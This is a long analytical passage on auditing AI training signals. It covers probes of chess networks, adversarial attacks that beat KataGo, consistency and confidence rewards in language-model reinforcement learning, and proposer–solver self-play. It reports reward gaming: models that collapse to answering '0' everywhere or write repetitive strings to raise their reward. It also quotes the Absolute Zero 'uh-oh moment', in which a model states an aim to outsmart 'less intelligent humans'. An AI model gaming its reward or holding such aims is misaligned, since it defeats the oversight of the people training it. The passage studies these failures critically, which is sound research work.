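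A successful probe for whether White has both bishops shows only that a layer holds this information in a form that a simple formula can extract. The information is already in the board position, and the rest of the network may ignore it. McGrath and colleagues caution that their method measures correlation and cannot establish causation. To show that the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the internal activity that represents it and see whether the output changes.

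A failed probe doesn't prove that a concept is absent either, because the network may represent it in a way that a linear formula can't detect. Like the sparse-autoencoder correction of reward models, probes can only find what someone has thought to look for.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people had not already defined. Like a probe, their method represents a concept as a list of weights on a layer's activity. Because they had no human definition to train on, they searched for the sparsest list that met constraints based on AlphaZero's play. They used the search tree as well as the network to find concepts behind multi-move plans.

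They then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. For novelty, they compared the network's internal activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and kept concepts containing information specific to AlphaZero's games. For teachability, they tested whether another AI agent with no prior knowledge of the concept could learn it and use it in a task.

The surviving concepts became chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The grandmasters attempted puzzles before and after studying examples with AlphaZero's moves. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

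The study, published in PNAS in 2025, is good evidence that people can learn concepts from a self-taught system without a ready-made vocabulary for them, but weaker evidence about how much they can learn. Four players are too few for a reliable estimate of the effect, and a before-and-after comparison does not by itself separate new understanding from practice. The filters also removed concepts that failed the teachability test, so we can infer little about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge from success with the remaining ones. The puzzles measured agreement with AlphaZero's choices, but an auditor would want to know whether a grandmaster who has learned a concept can predict where AlphaZero will go wrong.

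### Correct moves that the network discards

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program trained the same way as AlphaZero. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues reported that one of its networks looks ahead even without a search. The network's internal activity represents later moves in the correct line, and interfering with that activity makes the network less likely to choose the right first move. In 2025, Cruz identified more parts of this mechanism. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether the network plays the move that its look-ahead favours.

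Researchers used a technique called the logit lens to see which move a game-playing network would choose if it stopped calculating after a given layer. The technique passes the internal activity after that layer to the part of the network that chooses moves, and switches off the contributions of the layers in between. The moves get stronger at later layers, which suggests that the technique measures something real.

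Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer of the network favours the one clearly winning move but the final output is a different move. They also collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one. In 97 per cent, the network's value estimate favours the position after the correct move, which contradicts its choice of move.

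The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these positions. A probe identified the third move of the correct line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Interfering with the mechanism gave evidence that the network uses this information, which an ordinary probe can't provide. In one position, cutting a single connection that carries information about the third move back to the first reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

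The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the network's king and limit the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the internal activity away from these preferences, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that learned preferences for safe play override the solution that look-ahead found.

That explanation is plausible, but the intervention does not rule out others. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The network then solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to override. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a more aggressive player would do better on them anyway. The push also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. The researchers ran their causal tests on one network, although they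 found forgotten puzzles in several.

They also checked whether the training signal was at fault by rerunning the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle to see what π would have been. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the right answer, but the positions probably never occurred in training, where a preference for safe play usually helps. An auditor who found π correct would have learned nothing about this failure.

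### Mistakes that self-play did not expose

KataGo, an open-source Go program, also learns from games against itself and plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained other programs to beat it. These adversaries learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could query its network to anticipate replies, but they had no access to its weights and had to follow the ordinary rules.

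When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers prevented such passes and trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search visits per move, a superhuman setting. Yet it loses to human amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

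For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it used ten million visits per move, a search that can take over an hour on a good home computer. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

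All of this can happen even if every result in KataGo's training data is correct. Training reduces the average error over the positions that self-play produces, and an error in a very rare kind of position hardly affects that average. Suppose v is 0.98 in a position that is actually lost. The first term of AlphaZero's loss would then be (−1 − 0.98)², or about 3.9, close to its maximum of 4. If one training position in a million is like this, it adds about 0.000004 to the average loss. An auditor could therefore miss the problem even after replaying every game, confirming every winner and checking that the loss fell.

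A sample of ordinary games wouldn't expose these weaknesses in KataGo. The program had been public since 2019, and many professional players used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses before. They found them by training another program that was rewarded for beating KataGo, so their audit searched for the positions in which KataGo fails.

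### Repairs that new adversaries defeat

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the repaired networks. It won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

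Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developer's own, which had continued for another year with more positions added. New adversaries still beat the KataGo networks of December 2023 and May 2024. One of them used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions.

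For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had already met, but the last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately on less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing budget, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder.

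The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained this program from scratch on its own games. An adapted adversary still won 78 per cent of games against it, also with a ring attack, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because it may never lead a program to explore positions that reveal its blind spots if its only opponent shares them. They did not test this by training a program with another method.

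| Go program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, new trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
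| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates show that a defence can work against every known attack and fail against a new one. They do not measure precisely how much each defence helped, because they come from different adversaries with different amounts of training. To test a repaired program, an auditor has to train a new adversary against it. This can take a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

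### Learning from outcomes or from a model's opinion

In longer games, the final result comes too late to show which of hundreds of decisions helped. Developers may therefore reward progress along the way, such as a higher in-game score. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) studied how often such scores mislead, mainly in Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build competing civilisations. In 26 per cent of the pairs of Freeciv positions they compared under the default rules, the position with the higher current score led to the lower final score. For example, a player who invests in growth may score lower than others at first but higher by the end.

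To label a position, the researchers saved it, had Freeciv's built-in computer players continue the game from there eight times, and averaged the final scores. A person can inspect these replays and run them again. However, like AlphaZero's v, the label is limited because it depends on who continues the game. A stronger player might get more out of a position that the built-in players handled badly.

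A model trained on accurate labels still predicted poorly on new positions. The researchers trained a language model with a numerical output, much like AlphaZero's value network, to predict the labels of 2,583 positions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the labels on those positions, but only 0.16 on new ones. On misleading pairs from new games, it picked the better position 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

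Liu and colleagues had more success with a judge that compares two positions and predicts which will lead to the higher final score. To see how much the source of the labels mattered, they trained two such judges from the same 7-billion-parameter language model on the same 3,592 pairs. One learned from the replay outcomes and the other from the preferences of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which chose the position in each pair that it predicted would do better.

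On 600 misleading pairs from games that neither judge had trained on, the judge trained on outcomes had an accuracy of 0.610 (interval 0.481 to 0.677), and the judge trained on preferences had an accuracy of 0.391 (interval 0.239 to 0.482). On pairs where the scoreboard pointed the right way, the accuracies were 0.859 and 0.763. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself right on only 0.330 of a sample of the misleading pairs, so the judge trained on preferences appears to have learned its teacher's mistake of relying on the current score.

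The difference is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The two intervals overlap very slightly, and the upper one includes 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing. Each judge also comes from a single training run. At each judge's best point in training, the accuracies are 0.692 and 0.444 and the intervals no longer overlap, but choosing that point by test accuracy inflates both figures. A judge trained on outcomes for a larger set of 10,800 pairs reached an accuracy of 0.778 on the same test.

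Liu and colleagues used preferences from a model and did not collect human labels for these pairs, so the experiment does not show how a judge trained on human preferences would compare. Experienced Freeciv players might recognise a promising investment that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, or the scoreboard might mislead them too.

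## Rewarding answers that agree with each other

When nobody has written down the answer to a mathematics question, developers can have the model attempt it many times and reward it for being consistent or confident. Unlike a chess game, where the rules determine who won, such a question has nothing that settles which answer is right.

### Three rewards that need no answer key

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a question and attempt i ends in the answer aᵢ. Majority voting finds the most frequent answer, m, and scores each attempt against it:

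rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = m, otherwise 0

The agreement share gives partial credit to less popular answers:

rᵢ = (number of attempts that end in aᵢ) / n

Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. At each step the model assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided it is:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy H is 0.69 when the model is evenly split between two tokens, and 0.06 when it gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%. An entropy reward is the average of −H over an attempt, so it is highest when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all tokens.

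Anyone can read these rules in a minute, and an auditor can recompute the votes from the logged answers and the confidence scores from the saved model. But the formulas don't use the correct answer. If the 48s and 50s were swapped in the attempts at the ticket question, the vote would reward 50 just as it had rewarded 48. Any connection between these rewards and the truth has to come from the model's existing tendency to be right.

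### Sixteen attempts at one question

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question. Nine give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and the other three give three different wrong answers. Under majority voting, the mean reward is 9/16, or 0.5625, and the standard deviation is about 0.50. The group-relative update then produces these advantages:

| Reward | Nine attempts, same wrong answer | Four attempts, right answer | Three attempts, other answers |
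|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Majority vote | +0.88 | −1.13 | −1.13 |
| Agreement share | +0.84 | −0.69 | −1.61 |

Majority voting treats the right answer exactly like a stray guess. The agreement share penalises it less, but still makes it less likely.

The penalty for disagreeing grows as disagreement becomes rarer. When 15 of the 16 attempts give the wrong answer, each of them has an advantage of +0.26, while the remaining attempt has −3.87. When all 16 agree, every advantage is zero, so the question drops out of the update and its reward cannot reverse the mistake. By then the average reward has risen from 0.56 to 1 and accuracy has fallen from 0.25 to 0, so the reward–truth gap has grown from 0.31 to its maximum of 1.

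### A proof of collapse and its assumptions

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, present this process as a general result. Their proposition is that if training keeps maximising the majority reward, the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

The proof follows the probability of y* through one small update with learning rate η:

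change in log π(y*) ≈ η × π(y*) × ‖∇ log π(y*)‖²

Other answers earn no reward, so they add nothing to the right-hand side. The remainder cannot be negative, so log π(y*) keeps rising, and it can never exceed 0, the logarithm of 1. The published proof concludes that it must converge to 0. This doesn't follow from the rise alone, because a rising quantity can level off below its upper bound. The gap is easy to fix, because under the proof's assumptions the increase disappears only when the probability reaches 1.

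One of those assumptions is that y* is always the majority answer among the sampled attempts. But if a policy answers 48 with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.4, then 48 is the majority answer in 72 per cent of groups of 16, 50 is the majority in 14 per cent, and the rest are ties. Some updates therefore push the policy towards 50, although the average push is still towards 48. The proof also assumes a small learning rate and a negligible penalty for moving away from the original model. A strong penalty could stop the collapse before it is complete.

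The most important assumption is that the policy is tabular, meaning it stores a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every question. Training on one question then doesn't affect its answers to the others. A language model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one can improve or worsen its answers to others, which the proof doesn't account for.

The paper's experiments show that voting can work well before any collapse. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, three models trained on votes scored 51.0, 67.8 and 78.2 per cent, compared with 51.8, 67.4 and 78.2 per cent when trained with an answer key and the group-relative update. But the paper reports that performance under voting collapsed as training continued on one of these models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

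### Training runs that collapsed

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested which models can learn from such rewards. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions, with rewards based on an answer key, majority voting or self-certainty. Majority voting improved only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

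When trained with majority voting on science questions, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved at first and then collapsed after about 500 steps. Rahman and colleagues found that it had moved towards a single output, which maximises agreement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* gives the simplest example, a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem and so always matches the majority answer.

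This failure does not show in the reward curve, because agreement is perfect when the answer is always the same. Someone reading the transcripts would probably notice it within minutes, even without knowing any of the right answers. Although a single transcript that ends in 0 may look like an ordinary mistake, the reader would see the same answer to ten unrelated questions.

Confidence rewards fail differently. According to *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a policy can reduce its entropy by putting most of its probability on a few tokens and writing repetitive strings. After a phrase has appeared twenty times, the model can predict its next appearance with near certainty, so each repetition earns a high reward.

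Shafayat and colleagues also studied self-training on majority votes in 2025, and the later papers cite their work as evidence of collapse. The damage varied widely between models. Wilson and colleagues read the final scores from a graph in that study and compared them with the scores from training on true answers. Training on votes improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B as much as training on true answers did, but improved Qwen3-14B-Base only about 55 per cent as much. Qwen3-14B-Base's score on MATH-500 rose from 52 to 71 per cent with votes and to 86.5 per cent with true answers.

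### Why many wrong votes do little harm

Wilson and colleagues argue that voting often works because a language model doesn't learn each question separately. The training algorithm adds up the weight changes computed from all the questions in a batch and applies the sum to one set of weights. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote on the ticket question therefore has little effect on the model's answer to it, but does harm if wrong votes on many other questions push the weights in the same direction.

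To make this precise, they compare the update from votes with the update that an answer key would have produced on the same attempts:

vote update = (1 − β) × answer-key update + misdirection

The number β measures how much of the useful step is lost, which acts roughly like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is the part of the vote update at right angles to the answer-key update, so it changes what the model learns. Its length relative to the answer-key update, R, is given by:

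R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. For a single question, s_e is the typical size of the error and s_g is the typical size of the answer-key gradient. Across questions, ρ_e measures how far the errors point in the same direction, and ρ_g measures the same for the answer-key gradients.

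Suppose half of the votes are wrong, the two sizes are equal and ρ_g is 0.02, which is about what Wilson and colleagues measured on Qwen3-4B-Base. If the errors have no common direction, ρ_e is 0 and the errors increasingly cancel as the batch grows. R then falls from 0.71 for a single question to 0.29 for a batch of 256, and approaches zero for larger batches, even though half of the votes are still wrong. If the errors are as well aligned as the useful signal, R is 0.54 for a batch of 256 and never falls below 0.5.

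### Testing the argument on real gradients

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every attempt, so they could calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same attempts. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Answer-key updates from different questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84 with each other, because much of each update is specific to its questions. Vote updates matched answer-key updates almost as closely as answer-key updates matched each other. After the researchers corrected for the noise from sampling questions, the cosine between vote updates and answer-key updates was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models.

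They then deliberately corrupted the answer-key rewards. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, flipping 20 per cent of the rewards at random left the corrected cosine at 1.01 (the estimate can slightly exceed 1). Flipping the same share by a rule that rejected the longest correct attempts and accepted the shortest incorrect ones lowered it to 0.29. With 31 per cent flipped by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the one that uncorrupted rewards would give.

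This result explains why an auditor can't judge a training signal by its error rate alone. A grader that is wrong 20 per cent of the time can still push the model in the right direction if its mistakes are scattered, but if they always favour short answers, it pushes the model mostly in other directions. Confidence rewards have a similar weakness because they favour the same kind of attempt on every question. After the researchers controlled for length, the cosine for self-certainty was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models.

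Training on some questions also corrected wrong majorities on others. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on votes and tested on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the most frequent of its 64 answers was wrong on 66 of the problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce, and had become wrong on only three of the other 68. A tabular policy could not have improved on problems outside its training set.

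An experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports the same view. They replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which a mistaken vote would have rewarded. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their improvements with up to 70 per cent of the labels corrupted, but Llama models got worse once half of the labels were wrong.

### Where the case for voting runs out

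Similar updates do not guarantee similar models at the end of training. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent when rewards were based on votes, and to 84.5 per cent when they were based on an answer key. Doubling the batch did not close the gap in an earlier comparison at step 10, although larger batches should remove misdirection. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

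The runs lasted only 26 steps, and the researchers did not analyse the later ones, in which the model's entropy rose sharply. The runs therefore don't show what would have happened after 500 steps, when Rahman and colleagues saw their collapse. The model could also train without repeating a question, since 26 steps at 256 questions per step use about 6,700 of the 29,000 available. Rahman and colleagues had only 1,024 questions, so 500 steps at the batch size of 64 that they give for their smallest datasets would mean about 31 passes through them. Wilson and colleagues themselves warn that voting should fail when training returns to the same questions until errors accumulate.

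The constant answer also fits their theory, although they did not study it. If a model starts answering 0 to many unrelated questions, the votes push it in the same direction on all of them, so a larger batch does not cancel the errors. Scattered mistakes may therefore do little harm for a long time, until the model finds a shortcut that wins the vote on all kinds of questions. Neither study shows how many steps that takes.

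### Making the vote harder to exploit

*Co-rewarding* tries to prevent collapse by scoring the model's attempts against the majority vote from a separate set of answers. In one version, the model answers both the original question and a paraphrase, and the majority answer to each serves as the answer key for the other. The ticket question might become one about a discounted pair of shoes. In another version, the answer key is the majority answer from a copy of the model, called the teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the policy's weights, so a sudden change in the policy doesn't immediately change the answer key. A third version combines the two.

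The paper reports an average improvement of 3.31 per cent over other self-rewarding methods on mathematical tests, and 7.49 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The results for Qwen3-8B-Base are more mixed:

| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
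| Co-rewarding, paraphrases | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Co-rewarding, slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Co-rewarding, both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three versions beat ordinary voting on the first three tests but did worse than it on AIME, the hardest. Part of the large gains on GSM8K probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form, because the original model scored far lower on GSM8K than on MATH-500, even though GSM8K consists of school-level problems.

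These changes make collapse harder to reach, but a collapsed model would still be rewarded. A model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to every paraphrase, and once the teacher has caught up, it votes for 0 as well. The changes do even less to stop a real misconception, since a model that wrongly adds a fifth to the price of a ticket will do the same with shoes. The slow teacher may also make training less effective. When Wilson and colleagues took votes from a frozen copy of the original model, the labels were almost as accurate as those from current votes but delivered only 63 per cent of the useful update, compared with 98 per cent for current votes.

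*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proposes a reward based on the reasoning as well as the answer. The reward depends on how early in an attempt the model begins to favour its final answer and how steadily it keeps favouring it. The model tends to settle on an answer sooner in correct attempts. On MATH-500, however, this reward beat voting by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two problems out of 500.

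Rahman and colleagues changed the model before reinforcement learning instead of changing the reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on written-out solutions to about 43,500 problems. The resulting model improved when trained with majority voting, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. The solutions had passed a check of their final answers, so this method still relies on verified answers, but earlier in training.

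### Early warnings and what they cost

The most direct warning is a growing reward–truth gap, measured regularly on a small set of held-out questions with known answers. In the Qwen3-4B-Base experiment, the gap on the training questions grew from 0.09 to 0.15 when the model learned from votes, but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 when it learned from an answer key. The growth was therefore a sign of trouble before any visible collapse.

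With 100 questions, an auditor would notice if a model had begun to answer 0 to everything, but could easily miss a small change in accuracy. If the vote is right on about 35 per cent of questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points with 100 questions and 4 with 500. Asking the same questions each time makes changes easier to detect, because differences in difficulty between sets of questions no longer add noise.

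Measuring the diversity of answers requires no labels, but the result is easy to misread because answers to the same question also become more alike during successful training. When Qwen3-4B-Base learned from an answer key, the average share of attempts giving the most popular answer rose from 38 to 55 per cent over 26 steps, while the accuracy of that answer showed no clear trend. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, training with an answer key reduced the entropy of one model's reasoning even more than voting did. High diversity is not necessarily a good sign either. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models gave more varied responses than Qwen models but learned less that carried over to new problems.

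Comparing answers across different questions is more informative. If unrelated questions increasingly get the same final answer, the model has probably found a shortcut, and a program can count these repeats from the logs without any labels. The count will not detect a model that confidently gives a different wrong answer to each question. To find that failure, the auditor needs questions with known answers, but a few hundred are enough to start with and can be reused throughout training.

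## Tasks that the system writes for itself

A system that votes on its own answers still needs someone to supply the questions. In proposer–solver training, a model acting as proposer writes the tasks instead, and a model acting as solver attempts them. When the tasks are computer programs, running them gives the correct answers, so a person can check the rewards much more thoroughly than rewards based on a vote.

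### One task through Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model both to propose tasks and to solve them, with a different prompt for each role. The proposer sees six earlier tasks and writes a new Python program and an input for it. An interpreter runs the program to find the output. The task enters the training pool if the program runs without an error, uses no forbidden modules (such as those for random numbers and the system clock) and gives the same output when run twice.

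In one published example, the program takes a list of numbers and a limit, and finds the length of the longest unbroken stretch that contains no more different values than the limit allows. For the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and a limit of 2, the longest such stretch is the first four numbers, so the program returns 4. The solver receives the program and the input but not the output. It works through the list step by step, answers 4 and earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer in the right format would earn −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1.

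The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's eight attempts at the task that succeed:

proposer reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, otherwise 0

The proposer earns a reward of 0.625 if three of the solver's eight attempts succeed, and nothing if all succeed or all fail. The reward is highest, at 0.875, when only one attempt succeeds, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderately difficult tasks. A single lucky guess on a nearly impossible task can therefore earn the proposer the highest reward.

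The model also trains on two variations. In one it has to find an input that produces a given output, and in the other it has to write a program that fits several inputs and outputs. The process started from one program, which returns its input unchanged.

Training with Absolute Zero raised the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B from an average of 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of mathematics and coding. The best competing model, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6, but it started from the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from that version, so its lead over curated data depended on starting with a model that was better at code.

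### What a person can check

A person can read the program, run it again and compare the result with the solver's answer, without relying on the model's judgement. However, the automatic checks can miss programs that give inconsistent outputs. A program that gives an unusual output one time in ten would still produce matching outputs in 82 per cent of two-run tests. The published code also does both runs within one Python session. Python keeps the order of a set of words fixed within a session but can change it in the next, so a program that depends on this order would pass the check and could give a different answer later.

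A correct answer also reveals little about the reasoning behind it. In another published example, the solver must write a program that sorts a list, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Its program is correct and returns 17 for one test list and 5 for another. But in its written working, the solver uses the wrong weights, suggests that the supplied answers may contain errors, and "corrects" these two to 13 and 0. The reward depends on the program, so the faulty working doesn't lower it.

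It is harder to judge whether thousands of such tasks together teach anything useful. Each task can be valid even if the collection is repetitive or trains a skill that nobody needs. Reading a sample helps, but the only direct test is to train a model on the tasks and test it on different ones, as Zhao and colleagues did. When they trained only the solver role and not the proposer role, the average score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the proposer learning which tasks are useful.

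Zhao and colleagues also found worrying reasoning in several transcripts from a Llama-3.1-8B model, which they called the "uh-oh moment". In one transcript, the stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers concluded that this kind of training still needs oversight, even though people no longer have to prepare the tasks.

The main text does not report how often this happened or compare it with Llama's reasoning before training, so the passage is not evidence that self-written tasks caused such reasoning. But the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so training would reinforce such a passage if it led to a correct answer.

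### Training with and without a gate

Pu and colleagues tested whether the data gate or the reward does more to keep this kind of training stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver for up to 700 steps, varying the two roles' rewards and the gate. The solver was rewarded either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, as judged against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed. The gate was either on, admitting only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or off, admitting anything in a readable format.

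They ran seven of the eight possible combinations on two families of tasks. In the first, the solver predicts the output of a Python program. The second uses a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one answer, and the model cannot have seen the language before. The table gives accuracy on separate test questions.

| Gate | Solver rewarded for | Proposer's reward measured against | Python | Small language |
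|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Correct output | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Proposer's own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Correct output | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Correct output | Proposer's own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Proposer's own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

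On Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. A solver that never received correct answers did almost as well as one that received them, as long as the gate was in place. Without the gate, every model lost nearly all of its initial ability, and scores on finding inputs and writing code also collapsed.

Even a solver rewarded for correct outputs collapsed. Pu and colleagues explain that the proposer began to write programs whose output depends on details such as how Python orders a set or displays a decimal, so the "correct" output was partly arbitrary. This explains why a model would stop learning, but it is less clear why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero.

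The results on the small language are less dramatic. Each score comes from 150 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the gains with the gate on are barely distinguishable from chance. The two collapses under the agreement reward are much too large to be explained by chance. A solver rewarded for correct outputs stayed near its starting accuracy even without a gate, so Pu and colleagues' claim that no reward is sufficient without a gate holds only for Python. They attribute this to the design of the small language, which rules out ambiguous outputs, as the gate would otherwise have to do.

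### Why bad tasks can earn more than good ones

Under an agreement reward, a broken task can earn more than a sound one, so it can still influence training. Suppose 16 attempts at a sound but difficult task give one answer nine times, another four times and three others once each. The average agreement reward is (81 + 16 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 256, or 0.39. Now suppose the program in a broken task crashes, so there is no output to work out, and the solver gives the same stock answer in 15 of 16 attempts. The average reward is then 0.88.

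Attempts agree more easily on a broken or ambiguous task than on a sound one, because careful attempts at a sound task tend towards the right answer, which competes with any stock answer the solver might give. In the two ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement, the reward–truth gap rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver's attempts almost always agreed and were almost always wrong.

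This gap between reward and accuracy is an average over all tasks. Pu and colleagues take it as evidence that corrupted tasks received higher rewards than clean ones, but testing this directly would require comparing the rewards on the two kinds of task.

Giving the proposer access to the truth made the collapse faster. Of the two ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the one that scored its proposer against the interpreter reached the wrong consensus in fewer steps. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that such a proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, which make it easiest for the solver to settle on a uniform answer.

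This explanation does not fit well with the claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The reward formula suggests another possibility. The proposer receives a reward of 1 minus the solver's accuracy, so its reward is highest when all the solver's answers are wrong, even if they all agree. A proposer scored against the truth would then learn to supply the tasks on which agreement and correctness differ most. Because the solver is rewarded only for agreement, its reward would not correct these errors.

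The evidence for the paradox is also thin, because it comes from the speed of two Python runs that reached the same final result. On the small language, the run whose proposer had access to the truth finished with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The same combination of rewards caused no problems on either family of tasks when the gate was on.

### A leak that validation scores missed

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of failed tasks through the gate, in runs where neither role's reward used the truth. When they admitted 5 per cent of failed tasks, the reward–truth gap on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Validation accuracy, measured on separate Python questions of the same kind, fell only slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668.

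At a leak of 20 per cent, validation accuracy was still 0.651, so an auditor who watched only validation scores would have seen nothing wrong, although the training reward had already become a much poorer guide to correctness. Validation accuracy was 0.004 at a leak of 40 per cent.

Even that collapse did not show in the broader validation score that Pu and colleagues tracked, an average over a mixture of tasks. With the 40 per cent leak, the average was 0.329, slightly above its value of 0.313 before training. Someone comparing only those two figures would have concluded that the run was harmless. A comparison with the clean run, which had a strict gate and reached 0.619, would have exposed the problem, as would separate scores for each kind of task.

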